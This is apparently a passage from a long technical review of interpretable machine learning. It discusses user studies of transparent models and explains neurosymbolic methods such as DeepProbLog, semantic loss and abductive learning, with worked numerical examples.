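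Mammograms are harder for transparent models because the input is pixels. Mirai is a neural network that uses these images to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer years in advance. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on a talk by Rudin, describes how her team found that a Mirai-like black box relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. The team replaced some of its opaque parts with an explicit comparison of the two sides, and the much simpler model performed "nearly as well".

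The report gives no accuracy figures, and in screening a small gap in accuracy can mean many missed cancers. A radiologist can see where the simpler model found a difference between two images, which was not possible with the original model. But the images' pixels must first be turned into comparable features, and if a neural network does this, that step remains as opaque as in a concept bottleneck.

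### Weak baselines and prepared features

Researchers can exaggerate the advantage of deep learning by comparing it with a short clinical score, or that of transparent models by comparing them with a badly tuned black box. In 2019 Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that had compared machine learning with logistic regression for clinical predictions. Machine learning had no advantage on average in the comparisons at low risk of bias but did better in those at high risk, which suggests that flawed methods produced much of its apparent lead. But plain logistic regression is only one transparent model, and it performed worse than the GAM on both of Caruana's tasks.

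Selective publication is harder to correct for. Rudin took part in the credit challenge, the manhole project and the mammography work, and FICO tested its own product. Their results may be right, but a researcher who tries a scorecard, finds it much worse than a neural network and deploys the network has little reason to write a paper about the scorecard. Published cases can show that transparent models sometimes match black boxes, but not how often.

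In most of these cases, people had also done part of the work before the data reached any model. The pneumonia features include signs of lung collapse and fluid around the lungs, which someone had to read from a chest X-ray. One of the 23 features in the FICO challenge, the external risk estimate, combines several markers of risk into one number. A GAM that matches a black box on such features matches it only on the final step. To compare the whole process, researchers would have to give the black box the X-ray itself and count the radiologist's reading as part of the transparent model.

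## Experiments on whether people can use transparent models

Con Edison's engineers and the doctors who read the pneumonia plots found faults in models by looking inside them, but nobody compared them with similar people who could not look inside. Experiments can make this comparison by giving everyone the same predictions and showing only some participants how the model works. Researchers can also add features or concepts to see how well people handle them.

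### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. The two versions gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

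In the first experiment, about 250 people saw each of the four versions of the model, and 252 had no model. After practicing on ten apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for each of 12 more, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. The worst were those who saw all eight weights of a model that sums eight named features. Their average error was $129,000 higher than the best group's, on apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average. The paper's test statistics imply that they did worse even than people who saw no weights.

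Being able to guess the predictions did not make people follow them more closely. On ordinary apartments, estimates were about as far from the model's predictions whether people saw two weights or had an eight-feature model with hidden weights. The third experiment measured this in another way, as the share of the distance that people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

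Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The groups again did not differ significantly. All of them would have been more accurate on ordinary apartments if they had accepted the predictions.

To test whether people would catch a model's mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms accounted for $700,000 of its $1.5 million prediction. People who could see that weight had the information to spot the problem, yet they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see it. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights estimated $1.48 million on average.

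| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Catching mistakes with visible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated prices before seeing the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of predictions; half saw a warning about odd apartments | Worse without the warning, no difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. People who guessed the model's prediction well may also have stuck to their own guess, which was too high. The disadvantage remained when the fourth experiment removed the guessing, so sticking to a guess cannot be the whole explanation. A one-line warning removed the disadvantage, which suggests that better software could prevent it.

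The participants were members of the public who used an unfamiliar model for a few minutes. A loan officer who works with one scorecard for years might do much better. The experiments also tested whether people notice a bad prediction, whereas the engineers and doctors had checked whole models for faults.

### Data scientists and additive models

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether 11 data scientists could find errors planted in census data. They gave six of them a GAM trained on the data, with its plots, and the other five a boosted-tree model with SHAP explanations. For one error, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, the average age, which made predicted income spike at 38. Hospital staff had created a similar pattern in the pneumonia data by entering zero for normal heart rates.

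Four of the 11 noticed the false ages. Three noticed that two columns recorded the same education, three questioned the arbitrary ranges for working hours, and one saw that three job categories meant the same thing. That is 11 discoveries out of a possible 44, although the researchers had asked about the relevant columns directly. (The counts combine both tools, so they do not show which worked better.)

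The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Some leaned towards deploying a model even when its explanations were nonsense the researchers had made up, though more experienced people did this less. Caruana, who had led the work on the pneumonia GAM, co-wrote the study, so the criticism does not come from opponents of additive models.

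These results weaken Rudin's argument that readable models help people repair data. A plot can show a fault, but someone still has to recognise it. Con Edison's engineers were better placed to do that because they knew the grid, whereas the data scientists were looking at someone else's census records.

Two-feature terms are also difficult because the reader has to interpret a surface instead of a curve. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes giving a feature different curves under different conditions, such as one temperature curve for working days and another for weekends. In a study with 25 people, participants did better with these conditional curves than with a GAM that had two-feature terms, and so did the 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert. The questions on conditional curves always came first, after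 a warm-up, so the order may have affected the comparison.

### Longer rules and new terms

A model can be long in several ways, some harder for readers than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the data from the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long.

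Each extra rule added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new term added about six seconds. A new term is a name for a combination of conditions, such as "bad weather" for "windy, or raining and cold". Repeating the same condition in several rules made no significant difference. The number of rules and terms had no clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers told people to put accuracy ahead of speed and had already excluded those who found the task difficult.

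The researchers expected names to help, but people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a combination had a name than when the rules spelled it out each time. This is a concern for models that depend on named intermediate steps, such as concept bottlenecks. However, the names in the experiment were new to everyone, whereas a lender already knows what "debt ratio" means. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

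Length has a similar effect with machine-learned rules. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 66 students made predictions by hand using rules learned from credit-card data. They took less than half as long with the most compact rules as with the rules from two older methods.

### How many concepts people can handle

Image models take more work to use because the reader has to find the concepts in the picture first. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this with 125 people. Three groups ticked the concepts they saw in photographs of scenes, from a list of 8, 16 or 32. A program multiplied the ticked concepts by their weights and showed the resulting scores for four kinds of scene. A fourth group saw ten example images for each kind of scene instead of concepts.

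| Explanation | Time per photograph (seconds) | Concepts present that people ticked (%) | Model's prediction identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 | 71.7 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| Example images | 11.6 | | 60.0 |

People would identify 25% of the predictions by guessing. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct concepts led to the model's prediction, so someone who ticked every box correctly would have scored 100%. All the errors in the first three rows therefore came from people misjudging what was in the photographs. The concepts were barely more useful than the example images, which took less time.

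Participants also chose how many concepts they wanted, after seeing how much accuracy each number gave. Most chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32. They based this limit on participants' preferences, since nobody tried to use a longer list. Participants were worse at recognizing concepts when given 16 than when given 8, but their success at identifying the model's prediction hardly changed between 8 and 32. The researchers acknowledge that developers looking for errors may accept longer lists than the public.

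By comparison, the original concept bottleneck model for birds has 112 concepts, and M-CBM has 2,648 for ImageNet. A person could use either model only if each prediction depended on a few concepts.

### Whether readers understand the names

A short list of features is still useless to readers who don't know what the features mean. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood the features in two public data sets, from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest). The 54 usable responses gave about 13 ratings per feature. In data on phone customers, "contract" scored 1.70 and "partner" 2.88. In health data, the hardest feature was "hearing (left)", at 3.38, above the liver enzyme ALT. Rossberg and colleagues suspect that people knew what hearing was but not how the data set measured it. Users may therefore find a column with an everyday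 name less clear than a developer assumes.

They then took the ten most predictive features in each data set and kept the five that people understood best. Compared with using the five most predictive features, accuracy fell by up to 1.5 percentage points in three of four tests and rose by 0.2 points in the other. This suggests that models can use clearer features with little loss of accuracy, but the researchers judged the new explanations themselves and did not test them on users.

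Guide Labs faced a larger version of this problem with Steerling-8B, because a language model had named its 33,732 concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a study of whether people recognise them. For each concept, the company listed the words with the highest lift:

lift = frequency of the word in passages with the concept / frequency in all passages

If "pastry" makes up 0.2% of the words in passages about desserts and 0.004% of all words, its lift is 50.

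Nine people saw word lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They suggested a name for each and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They said yes in 55% of responses, were unsure in 27% and said no in 17%. Agreement was moderate. Differences between concepts accounted for 43% of the variation in ratings, and for 53% of concepts the raters all agreed on whether the words were coherent.

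Eight people then rated how well names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing who or what had written each name. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and the names people had written averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them, so the raters were not approving every plausible-sounding name.

Guide Labs says that the study tests its naming method and does not certify each concept. It also says that some concepts need expert raters, and that raters judged the names against word lists instead of full documents. The second stage covered only about one concept in 1,000. The sample also drew equally from each large subject area, although 38% of the concepts are scientific, so the averages may not hold for the whole library. The words came from labelled training text, so the results show that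 people accept the names as descriptions of that text. They don't show that anyone can use the concepts to predict or check what Steerling writes.

### One prediction or the whole model

People may understand one prediction without understanding the model. A local explanation covers a single case, such as the points that made up one applicant's score, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour on every case. The two kinds of explanation need different tests. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) uses a local task, in which people predict bike rentals for a given day and time while looking at a GAM's curves. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) uses a global task, in which people study a GAM and write five insights for a bike-rental company's managers.

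Supporters of large transparent models could reply that most users need only local explanations. A model might have thousands of terms, but if ten of them determine the result in a case, the user can read those ten. The rule experiments give this some support. Going from two rules to ten added only eight or nine seconds, probably because people could skip the rules that did not apply.

However, a short explanation is accurate only if the omitted terms hardly matter. In Caruana's readmission model, the six largest terms accounted for about 30% of one patient's extra risk. A model can be trained so that a few terms matter most, like the bird model whose predictions almost never changed when Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per species. Steerling-8B limits its list of concepts for each token to 32 named and 128 unnamed ones. The 32 named concepts alone reach the limit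 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend, and a 100-word answer has at least 100 such lists.

Even a short and complete explanation may not help people catch mistakes. Two weights and a constant fully explained every price the two-feature apartment model produced, but people who saw these numbers were worse at noticing an absurd price.

People can also read a local explanation as if it were global. In the earlier lending example, an applicant who saw that late payments added 0.9 to the total might conclude that a clean record would have cut the risk from 33% to 17%. The true figure was 11%, because a clean record also earns a deduction and removes the pair term. Lage and colleagues tested three kinds of question and found that those about changed inputs were the hardest. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them than to predict the output, and usually made more mistakes. *Explanation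 Navigator* (2026) reports an experiment with 316 people on overgeneralizing from local explanations. It compares ordinary explanations with ones that state their scope or come with a conversational guide.

Some faults are also hard to find by reviewing one case at a time. The pneumonia model's asthma term would stand out only in the explanation for a patient with asthma, and by then the hospital might be about to send that patient home. To find it earlier, someone would have to review every term, which is feasible for the pneumonia model but hardly feasible for the readmission model.

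## How neural networks and symbolic reasoning are combined

People have to review a learned additive model term by term because they can't know in advance what it will learn. In a neurosymbolic system, people usually write part of the model as rules, and a neural network learns the rest. How much of the finished system they can read depends on where the rules are used. In some designs the rules produce every answer, while in others they influence training but are not part of the finished system.

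### What the word covers

De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, give a strict definition with two ingredients. A logic determines whether a sentence is true in each possible state of the world, and a belief function, usually computed by a neural network, gives each state a weight. Neurosymbolic inference multiplies the two and adds up the results:

F(sentence) = Σ logic(sentence, state) × belief(state), summed over all states

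The definition uses an integral so that it also covers continuous quantities. In the paper's example, a network processes a camera image from a mathematics department, and the sentence is "if someone is happy, they have a coffee or a publication". Suppose the network gives happiness a probability of 0.6, coffee 0.5 and a publication 0.2, and treats them as independent. The sentence is false only if someone is happy and has neither, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24, so it is true with probability 0.76.

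The definition also allows fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. If happiness is fully true and coffee and publication are each half true, one common fuzzy logic adds the two halves and counts the sentence as completely true. If the halves were probabilities of independent events, the sentence would be true with probability 0.75. Fuzzy systems can be faster, but their numbers are not probabilities.

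Many researchers use the word more loosely. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, describe a well-known scheme by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, which has six types:

- ordinary neural networks whose inputs and outputs are symbols, such as language models
- symbolic programs that call a neural network, such as AlphaGo, which searches through possible moves in the game of Go and uses networks to guide the search
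- networks that turn raw data into symbols for a separate reasoning program
- networks that learn from examples produced by symbolic rules
- networks with rules built into their weights or training loss
- networks with a complete symbolic reasoner inside them, which Kautz said nobody had built

Scaraggi and colleagues note that the field has no universally accepted scheme for classifying these combinations. In *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) use three groups, depending on whether the symbolic part, the neural part or neither dominates.

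A system can be called neurosymbolic whether or not it is readable. In the loosest usage, the term covers any chatbot. De Smet and De Raedt show that even their strict definition covers both DeepProbLog, which keeps its rules in the running system, and semantic loss, which does not. Their definition concerns how a system computes with beliefs and logic, but not whether it still does so after training.

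Combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning is an idea about as old as neural networks. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified neurons as a logical calculus. In 1994 Towell and Shavlik's KBANN inserted hand-written rules into a network and extracted rules from it after training. In 1999 Garcez and Zaverucha's CILP combined logic programs with backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight in a network affects its error. Yearly workshops began in 2005, and interest revived in the mid-2010s along with deep learning. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) turned rules into a training penalty, and *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) put neural networks inside a logic programming language. Abductive learning, in which a reasoning program corrects a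 network's labels, followed in 2019. More recently, researchers have connected language models to proof checkers and other symbolic tools.

### Logic that runs on a network's outputs

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a language in which a programmer writes logical rules and assigns probabilities to facts. In DeepProbLog, a neural network can supply those probabilities. The standard example is a two-line program that adds two handwritten digits. One line declares a network that takes an image and outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The other is the rule that images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit A, Y shows the digit B, and Z = A + B.

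Suppose the network reads the first image as "1" with probability 0.8 and "7" with probability 0.2, and the second as "2" with probability 0.9 and "3" with probability 0.1. The program multiplies the probabilities for each possible reading and applies the rule:

| First image | Second image | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 9 |
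| 7 | 3 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 10 |

The sum is therefore 3 with probability 0.72. If several readings gave the same sum, the program would add their probabilities.

Multiplying assumes that the two readings are independent. Marra and colleagues point out that neurosymbolic AI does not require this assumption. A DeepProbLog program can make two symbols depend on a shared cause, and other systems model the dependence directly.

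The network can learn to read digits even if nobody labels them and the training data contain only the sums. For each pair of images, training minimises −log P, where P is the probability that the program gives to the correct sum. If the correct sum in the example is 3, the loss is −log 0.72, or 0.33. If it is 9, the loss is 1.71, and training has to change the network. The probability of a 9 is

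P(9) = p₁(7) × p₂(2) + p₁(1) × p₂(8) + eight similar products

where p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for the two images. Only the product for 7 and 2 is above zero. Raising p₁(7) by a small amount raises P(9) by 0.9 times as much, because p₂(2) is 0.9. Raising p₁(1) has no effect, because p₂(8) is zero. Backpropagation then works out which weights in the network would raise p₁(7). The ten probabilities for an image must add up to 1, so "1" becomes less likely. A label on the sum has corrected the reading of one digit.

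This also works when the network starts untrained. At first it gives every digit a probability of about 0.1, so a sum of 3 has four equally likely readings and provides little information. But a sum of 0 is possible only if both digits are 0, and a sum of 18 only if both are 9. Once the network recognises 0s, it can learn 1s from pairs that sum to 1, and so on.

In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), Manhaeve and colleagues compared this program with an ordinary network that looks at both images and predicts the sum directly. After training on 3,000 pairs, DeepProbLog was right 92% of the time and the ordinary network 78%. The ordinary network has to learn 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's has to learn only ten digits. The researchers then changed the program to add two-digit numbers, and it was right 93% of the time using the same digit reader without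 further training.

Labels on the result are not always enough. When the sum was also an image, the network learned to classify every digit as 0, a reasoning shortcut that obeys the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. The researchers had to add a term to the loss that rewarded predicting a variety of digits.

The same design can work on text. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a network reads a short story and gives probabilities for relations such as "sister" or "parent". Kinship rules then combine the relations. For example, if A is B's sister and B is C's father, then A is C's aunt. The training data may include only the answer to the final question.

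### Rules as a training penalty

Semantic loss measures how likely a network's outputs are to obey a rule. Let α be the rule and p₁, …, pₙ the network's probabilities for n yes-or-no outputs. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

L(α, p) = −log Σ ( Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pⱼ) )

The sum covers every combination of outputs that obeys the rule. In each combination, i runs over the outputs that are "yes" and j over those that are "no". The loss is zero if the network assigns a probability of 1 to a combination that obeys the rule, and it grows as the total probability of such combinations falls.

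Take a network that sorts pictures into three categories, with the rule that exactly one category applies. If its outputs are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability that exactly one is "yes" is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.572

and the semantic loss is 0.56. If the outputs are 0.95, 0.02 and 0.02, the probability is 0.914 and the loss is 0.09. The developer multiplies this number by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary loss.

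Calculating the penalty doesn't require the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled images, where it pushes the network towards assigning each image to a single category. With only 100 labelled images of digits and many unlabelled ones, Xu and colleagues used the penalty to raise a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When every image had a label, the penalty made no significant difference.

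Semantic loss depends only on what a rule means, so equivalent ways of writing the rule give the same loss. Fuzzy logic lacks this property. When Xu and colleagues translated the "exactly one" rule into fuzzy logic, one version was completely true whatever the network's outputs, so it could not guide training. However, according to *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024), semantic loss is limited to propositional logic, whose statements are about a fixed list of facts. DeepProbLog uses the more expressive first-order logic, whose rules can contain variables, such as "any images X and Y".

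After training, the developer keeps the network and discards the loss function, including the rule. The finished network has the same layers and connections as one trained without the penalty, but different weights. A user cannot find the rule in it, and the network can break the rule on a new case.

Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens by training a network to find the shortest route across a small grid with some connections missing. The network answered "yes" or "no" for each connection. Without the penalty, only 7% of its outputs formed a valid route. With the penalty, 70% did, but only 29% of all outputs were the correct route.

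Marra and colleagues therefore distinguish between encouraging a network to comply and enforcing compliance. A developer could add a short, readable program that checks each route and rejects the invalid ones. This would guarantee that every accepted route is valid, but the program would be a new symbolic component, not a product of the penalty.

### A solver that corrects the labels

In abductive learning, a reasoning program works backwards from a known answer to the symbols that could explain it. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes the procedure. In the digit example, with a correct sum of 9, it goes as follows:

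1. The network reads the images as 1 and 2, its most likely digits.
2. The reasoning program checks whether these symbols lead to the correct answer. They don't, because 1 + 2 = 3.
3. The program lists the readings that would give 9. There are ten, from 0 and 9 to 9 and 0.
4. It selects the reading that best fits the network's probabilities. This is 7 and 2, with a probability of 0.18.
5. The network trains on "7" and "2" as if a person had written those labels.

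The corrected labels always obey the rules, but they may still be wrong. Suppose the sum is 4, and a half-trained network gives a probability of 0.30 to the reading "1 and 3" and 0.20 to "3 and 1". Abductive learning selects the first and treats it as certain. If the images show 3 and 1, the network learns two wrong labels, which makes another wrong selection more likely. Earlier work cited in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) tries to reduce such errors, for example by training a model to locate the inconsistent symbols before the solver repairs them.

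A program can also learn the rules this way. *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data* (2020) presents a system that searches for logical rules and symbol labels together, using each candidate set of rules to narrow the possible labels. A person can read the rules, but they come from past cases, so they need checking, as the asthma rule in the pneumonia data did.

### Why the rules need not be differentiable

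A function is differentiable if we can calculate a slope that describes how a tiny change in its input affects its output. Neural networks learn from these slopes, and many people believe that the symbolic part of a neurosymbolic system must be differentiable too. Addition of whole numbers is not differentiable, because a digit cannot change from 1 to 1.001, and neither is a program that searches for a valid timetable.

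Marra and colleagues list the belief that symbolic rules must be differentiable among the field's misconceptions. Training depends on how the probability of the right answer changes with the network's probabilities, which can be calculated without differentiating the rule. In the digit example, the rule only determines which products are included in P(9), and those products are smooth functions of the network's outputs. This lets Valentin and colleagues run their system with any program that gives a definite output for each combination of symbols.

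Abductive learning avoids the problem by having the solver pass labels to the network rather than slopes. *EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) showed that the two approaches are closely related. Its method gives each possible reading a share of the label instead of selecting one reading. In the example where the sum is 4, "1 and 3" gets 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 and "3 and 1" gets 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. The network then trains on these shares as fixed numbers.

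Seibt and colleagues proved that, if the shares are exact, this changes the network in the same way as differentiating through the whole system. For two readings with probabilities A and B, the reason is a standard identity, in which ∇ stands for the slopes with respect to the network's weights:

∇ log(A + B) = A/(A + B) × ∇ log A + B/(A + B) × ∇ log B

DeepProbLog calculates the left side. The right side uses only the shares and the network's own slopes, so any solver that can calculate the shares will work. If the solver only estimates the shares, the two methods can give different results.

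Other methods use a solver that returns a single best answer and no probabilities. Marra and colleagues describe one method that calls the solver several times with slightly altered inputs and estimates a slope from the differences between its answers.

### The cost of considering every reading

Weighted model counting adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that obey a set of rules. It is #P-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case could also quickly count the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists.

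Digit addition shows how fast the work can grow. Two N-digit numbers have 10^(2N) possible readings: 100 for single digits, 10^8 for four digits and 10^30 for 15. Knowing the sum reduces this to at most 10^N, because the first number then determines the second. *A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) counts 6 ways to get 13 from two digits and 64 ways to get 135 from two two-digit numbers. In the paper's tests, DeepProbLog's running time rose about a hundredfold with each extra digit, and training with four-digit numbers took too long to finish.

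They also write that exact inference with 15 digits would mean going through about 10^15 options, which is true of a program that lists them all. A program can instead work from right to left, as children learn to do at school, and track only the probability that each column matches the known sum, with and without a carry. Each column has 100 pairs of digits and two possible carries, so 15 columns take about 3,000 steps, and the result is still exact. *Scaling Integer Arithmetic in Probabilistic Programs* (Cao, Garg and colleagues, 2023) uses the structure of arithmetic more generally, by writing numbers in binary, and reports exact results for much larger ranges of integers than other methods can handle. The hardness result therefore means that no method is fast for all rules, though particular rules may be easy.

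**Compiling the rules into a circuit.** An arithmetic circuit is a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications that gives the same total as listing every combination. In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, Mary calls if an alarm sounds and she hears it, and the alarm sounds if there is a burglary or an earthquake. The probabilities are 0.1 for a burglary, 0.2 for an earthquake and 0.5 for hearing the alarm. Instead of listing all eight combinations, a circuit can calculate

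0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.14

The 0.9 is the probability of no burglary, and it keeps the circuit from double-counting the case where a burglary and an earthquake both happen. A second pass through the circuit computes the gradients needed for training.

The circuit stays the same when the network's probabilities change, so the program builds it only once. Single-digit addition needs just 19 circuits, one for each possible sum. For the largest program that Manhaeve and colleagues tested, building a circuit took 1.3 seconds on average, and using the circuit and network took 0.05 seconds. But for some rules the circuit grows exponentially, and the program may run out of time or memory before it finishes building it.

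**Searching and stopping early.** Valentin and colleagues use a search instead of building a circuit. Their program fixes one symbol at a time and checks whether the result is already certain. If the target sum is 3 and the first digit is 7, no second digit can make the sum 3, so the program discards all ten possibilities at once. It can also stop early and give a range guaranteed to contain the true probability. In the original example, ruling out the 7 lowers the highest possible probability of a 3 from 1 to 0.8, and confirming the reading "1 and 2" raises the lowest from 0 to 0.72. If the program stops there, it can report the midpoint, 0.76, with an error of at most 0.04. In a test with random digit probabilities, ProbLog ran out of time from seven digits upwards, while this search still finished on some longer numbers.

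**Sampling.** A program can draw readings at random from the network's probabilities and keep the ones that fit the label. In the example, about 72 draws in 100 would fit a label of 3. But early in training, almost none may fit. If an untrained network considers all digits equally likely, a random reading of two 15-digit numbers has at most one chance in 10^15 of giving the right sum. More elaborate sampling methods actively search for readings that fit. Drawing samples also breaks the chain of slopes, and the usual repair, an estimator called REINFORCE, can be very noisy. The method of Seibt and colleagues doesn't need a repair because it uses the samples only to estimate each reading's share of the label.

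**Learning to approximate the logic.** van Krieken and colleagues train a second neural network to imitate the calculation. Their program generates probabilities for the digits, samples digits from them, adds these by the ordinary rule and uses the result to train the second network. It can produce as many examples as it needs without real images. The second network then provides the slopes for training the digit reader. When adding two 15-digit numbers, the trained system got the whole sum right 75.9% of the time if it added the most likely digits by the rule. A reader with 99% accuracy on single digits would do about as well, since 0.99^30 is 0.74. Accuracy fell to 54.7% when the second network predicted the sum itself.

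How the approximation is used affects readability as well as accuracy. If it is used only in training, the running system still adds by a rule that anyone can check, but if it also produces the answers, it replaces that rule with another black box.

### Which parts a person can read

The table describes each design as it runs after training, assuming that abductive learning keeps its rules to derive the answers.

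| Design | Part that produces the answer | Readable | Not readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Network, then rules | The rules, the probability of each symbol, and the steps from symbols to answer | How the network turns an image or text into symbols |
| Semantic loss | Network alone | The names of the outputs | The whole computation from input to output |
| Abductive learning | Network, then rules | The rules, the predicted symbols, and the steps from symbols to answer | How the network turns an image or text into symbols |
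| Learned approximation, predicting answers itself | Two networks | The probability of each symbol | Both the perception and the reasoning |

Abductive learning can also leave a useful training record of each label the solver changed and which rule the original label broke. With semantic loss, a developer can read the rule the network was trained to follow in the training code, but this doesn't show whether the network follows it.

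If the rules stay in the system, a user can correct a misread digit and the program will recalculate the sum. As in a concept bottleneck, this helps only if the symbol means what its name suggests.

Even explicit rules can give confusing explanations when the symbols are uncertain. Suppose a network reads each of two images as 1 with probability 0.4, 2 with probability 0.3 and 3 with probability 0.3. The most likely reading is "1 and 1", which has probability 0.16 and gives a sum of 2. But "1 and 3", "3 and 1" and "2 and 2" all give 4, with a total probability of 0.33, so DeepProbLog would answer 4. A user who saw only the most likely digit for each image would think the program had added incorrectly. To follow the answer, the user needs all three readings, and a larger problem might have millions. A system that adds only the most likely digits is easier to follow, but it ignores some of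 the network's uncertainty.

The reasoning can also be too long to read. Marra and colleagues call neurosymbolic models interpretable by design only when the symbolic reasoning is limited in complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in both parts of the system. They note that modern solvers can handle problems with millions of variables, which no person could work through. A person might still check such a solver's answer, since checking a timetable for clashes is much easier than producing a timetable without any. But if the solver's answer is that no such timetable exists, its full reasoning may be as hard to follow as a neural network's.

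## Experiments on neurosymbolic systems

When people write part of a model as rules, the network has less to learn. A neurosymbolic system should therefore need less data than an ordinary network and do better on problems longer than any in its training data. Experiments on tasks with exact rules support both expectations. But a system can answer correctly even when its symbols don't mean what their names suggest, and tests that score only the answers don't detect this.

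### Longer sums and longer lists

After training on single-digit sums, DeepProbLog could handle two-digit sums without further training. Manhaeve and colleagues had written the addition rule themselves, so the test shows that the system can reuse its digit reader but not that it learned to add.

Marra and colleagues point to systems that learned more of the task. Neural Logic Machines, introduced in 2019, learned to sort short lists without being given a sorting rule, and could then sort longer ones. They apply the same small learned functions to every pair of items, so what they learn about two items still holds when the list grows. But they receive the comparisons between items as facts, so the task involves no perception. Another method trained a network and its symbolic reasoning together. It beat purely neural baselines on sums longer than those in training and on Tower of Hanoi puzzles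 with more disks, though Marra and colleagues don't say by how much.

### Answering questions about images

To answer "How many red cubes are left of the sphere?", a neurosymbolic system can write a short program and run it:

1. Find the sphere.
2. Find everything to the left of it.
3. Keep the red cubes.
4. Count them.

In NS-CL, a 2019 system, networks learn what "red" looks like and how to turn a question into a program made of operations, such as "find" and "count", that people define in advance. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence: A Task-Directed Survey in the Black-Box Models Era* (Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro, 2025) reports that NS-CL was almost perfect on CLEVR, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes. The survey also reports that NS-CL did well on real photographs and needed only 10% of the training data.

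The programs reduced the amount of training data needed and made the reasoning readable, but they weren't necessary for high accuracy. MAC, an end-to-end network from 2018, had already answered 98.9% of the CLEVR questions correctly.

### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, set this puzzle for a simulated robot arm, with blocks in place of disks. They compared three systems:

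- The end-to-end system was π0, a large network that turns camera images and a written command into arm movements. The researchers trained it further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games, with the command "Play Towers of Hanoi".
- The guided system was also π0, but it received a correct instruction for each step, such as which block to pick up.
- The neurosymbolic system learned from 50 demonstrations of moving a single block. A solver inferred the rules from these, and a planner used the rules to work out the moves. Small networks located the blocks and controlled the arm.

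The neurosymbolic system learned its rules from demonstrations, though a person labeled the steps in them. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), which introduced the method, prints the rule the system learned for the puzzle, and anyone who knows the game can check it: a disk can move if nothing lies on top of it, nothing lies on top of its destination, and the destination is larger.

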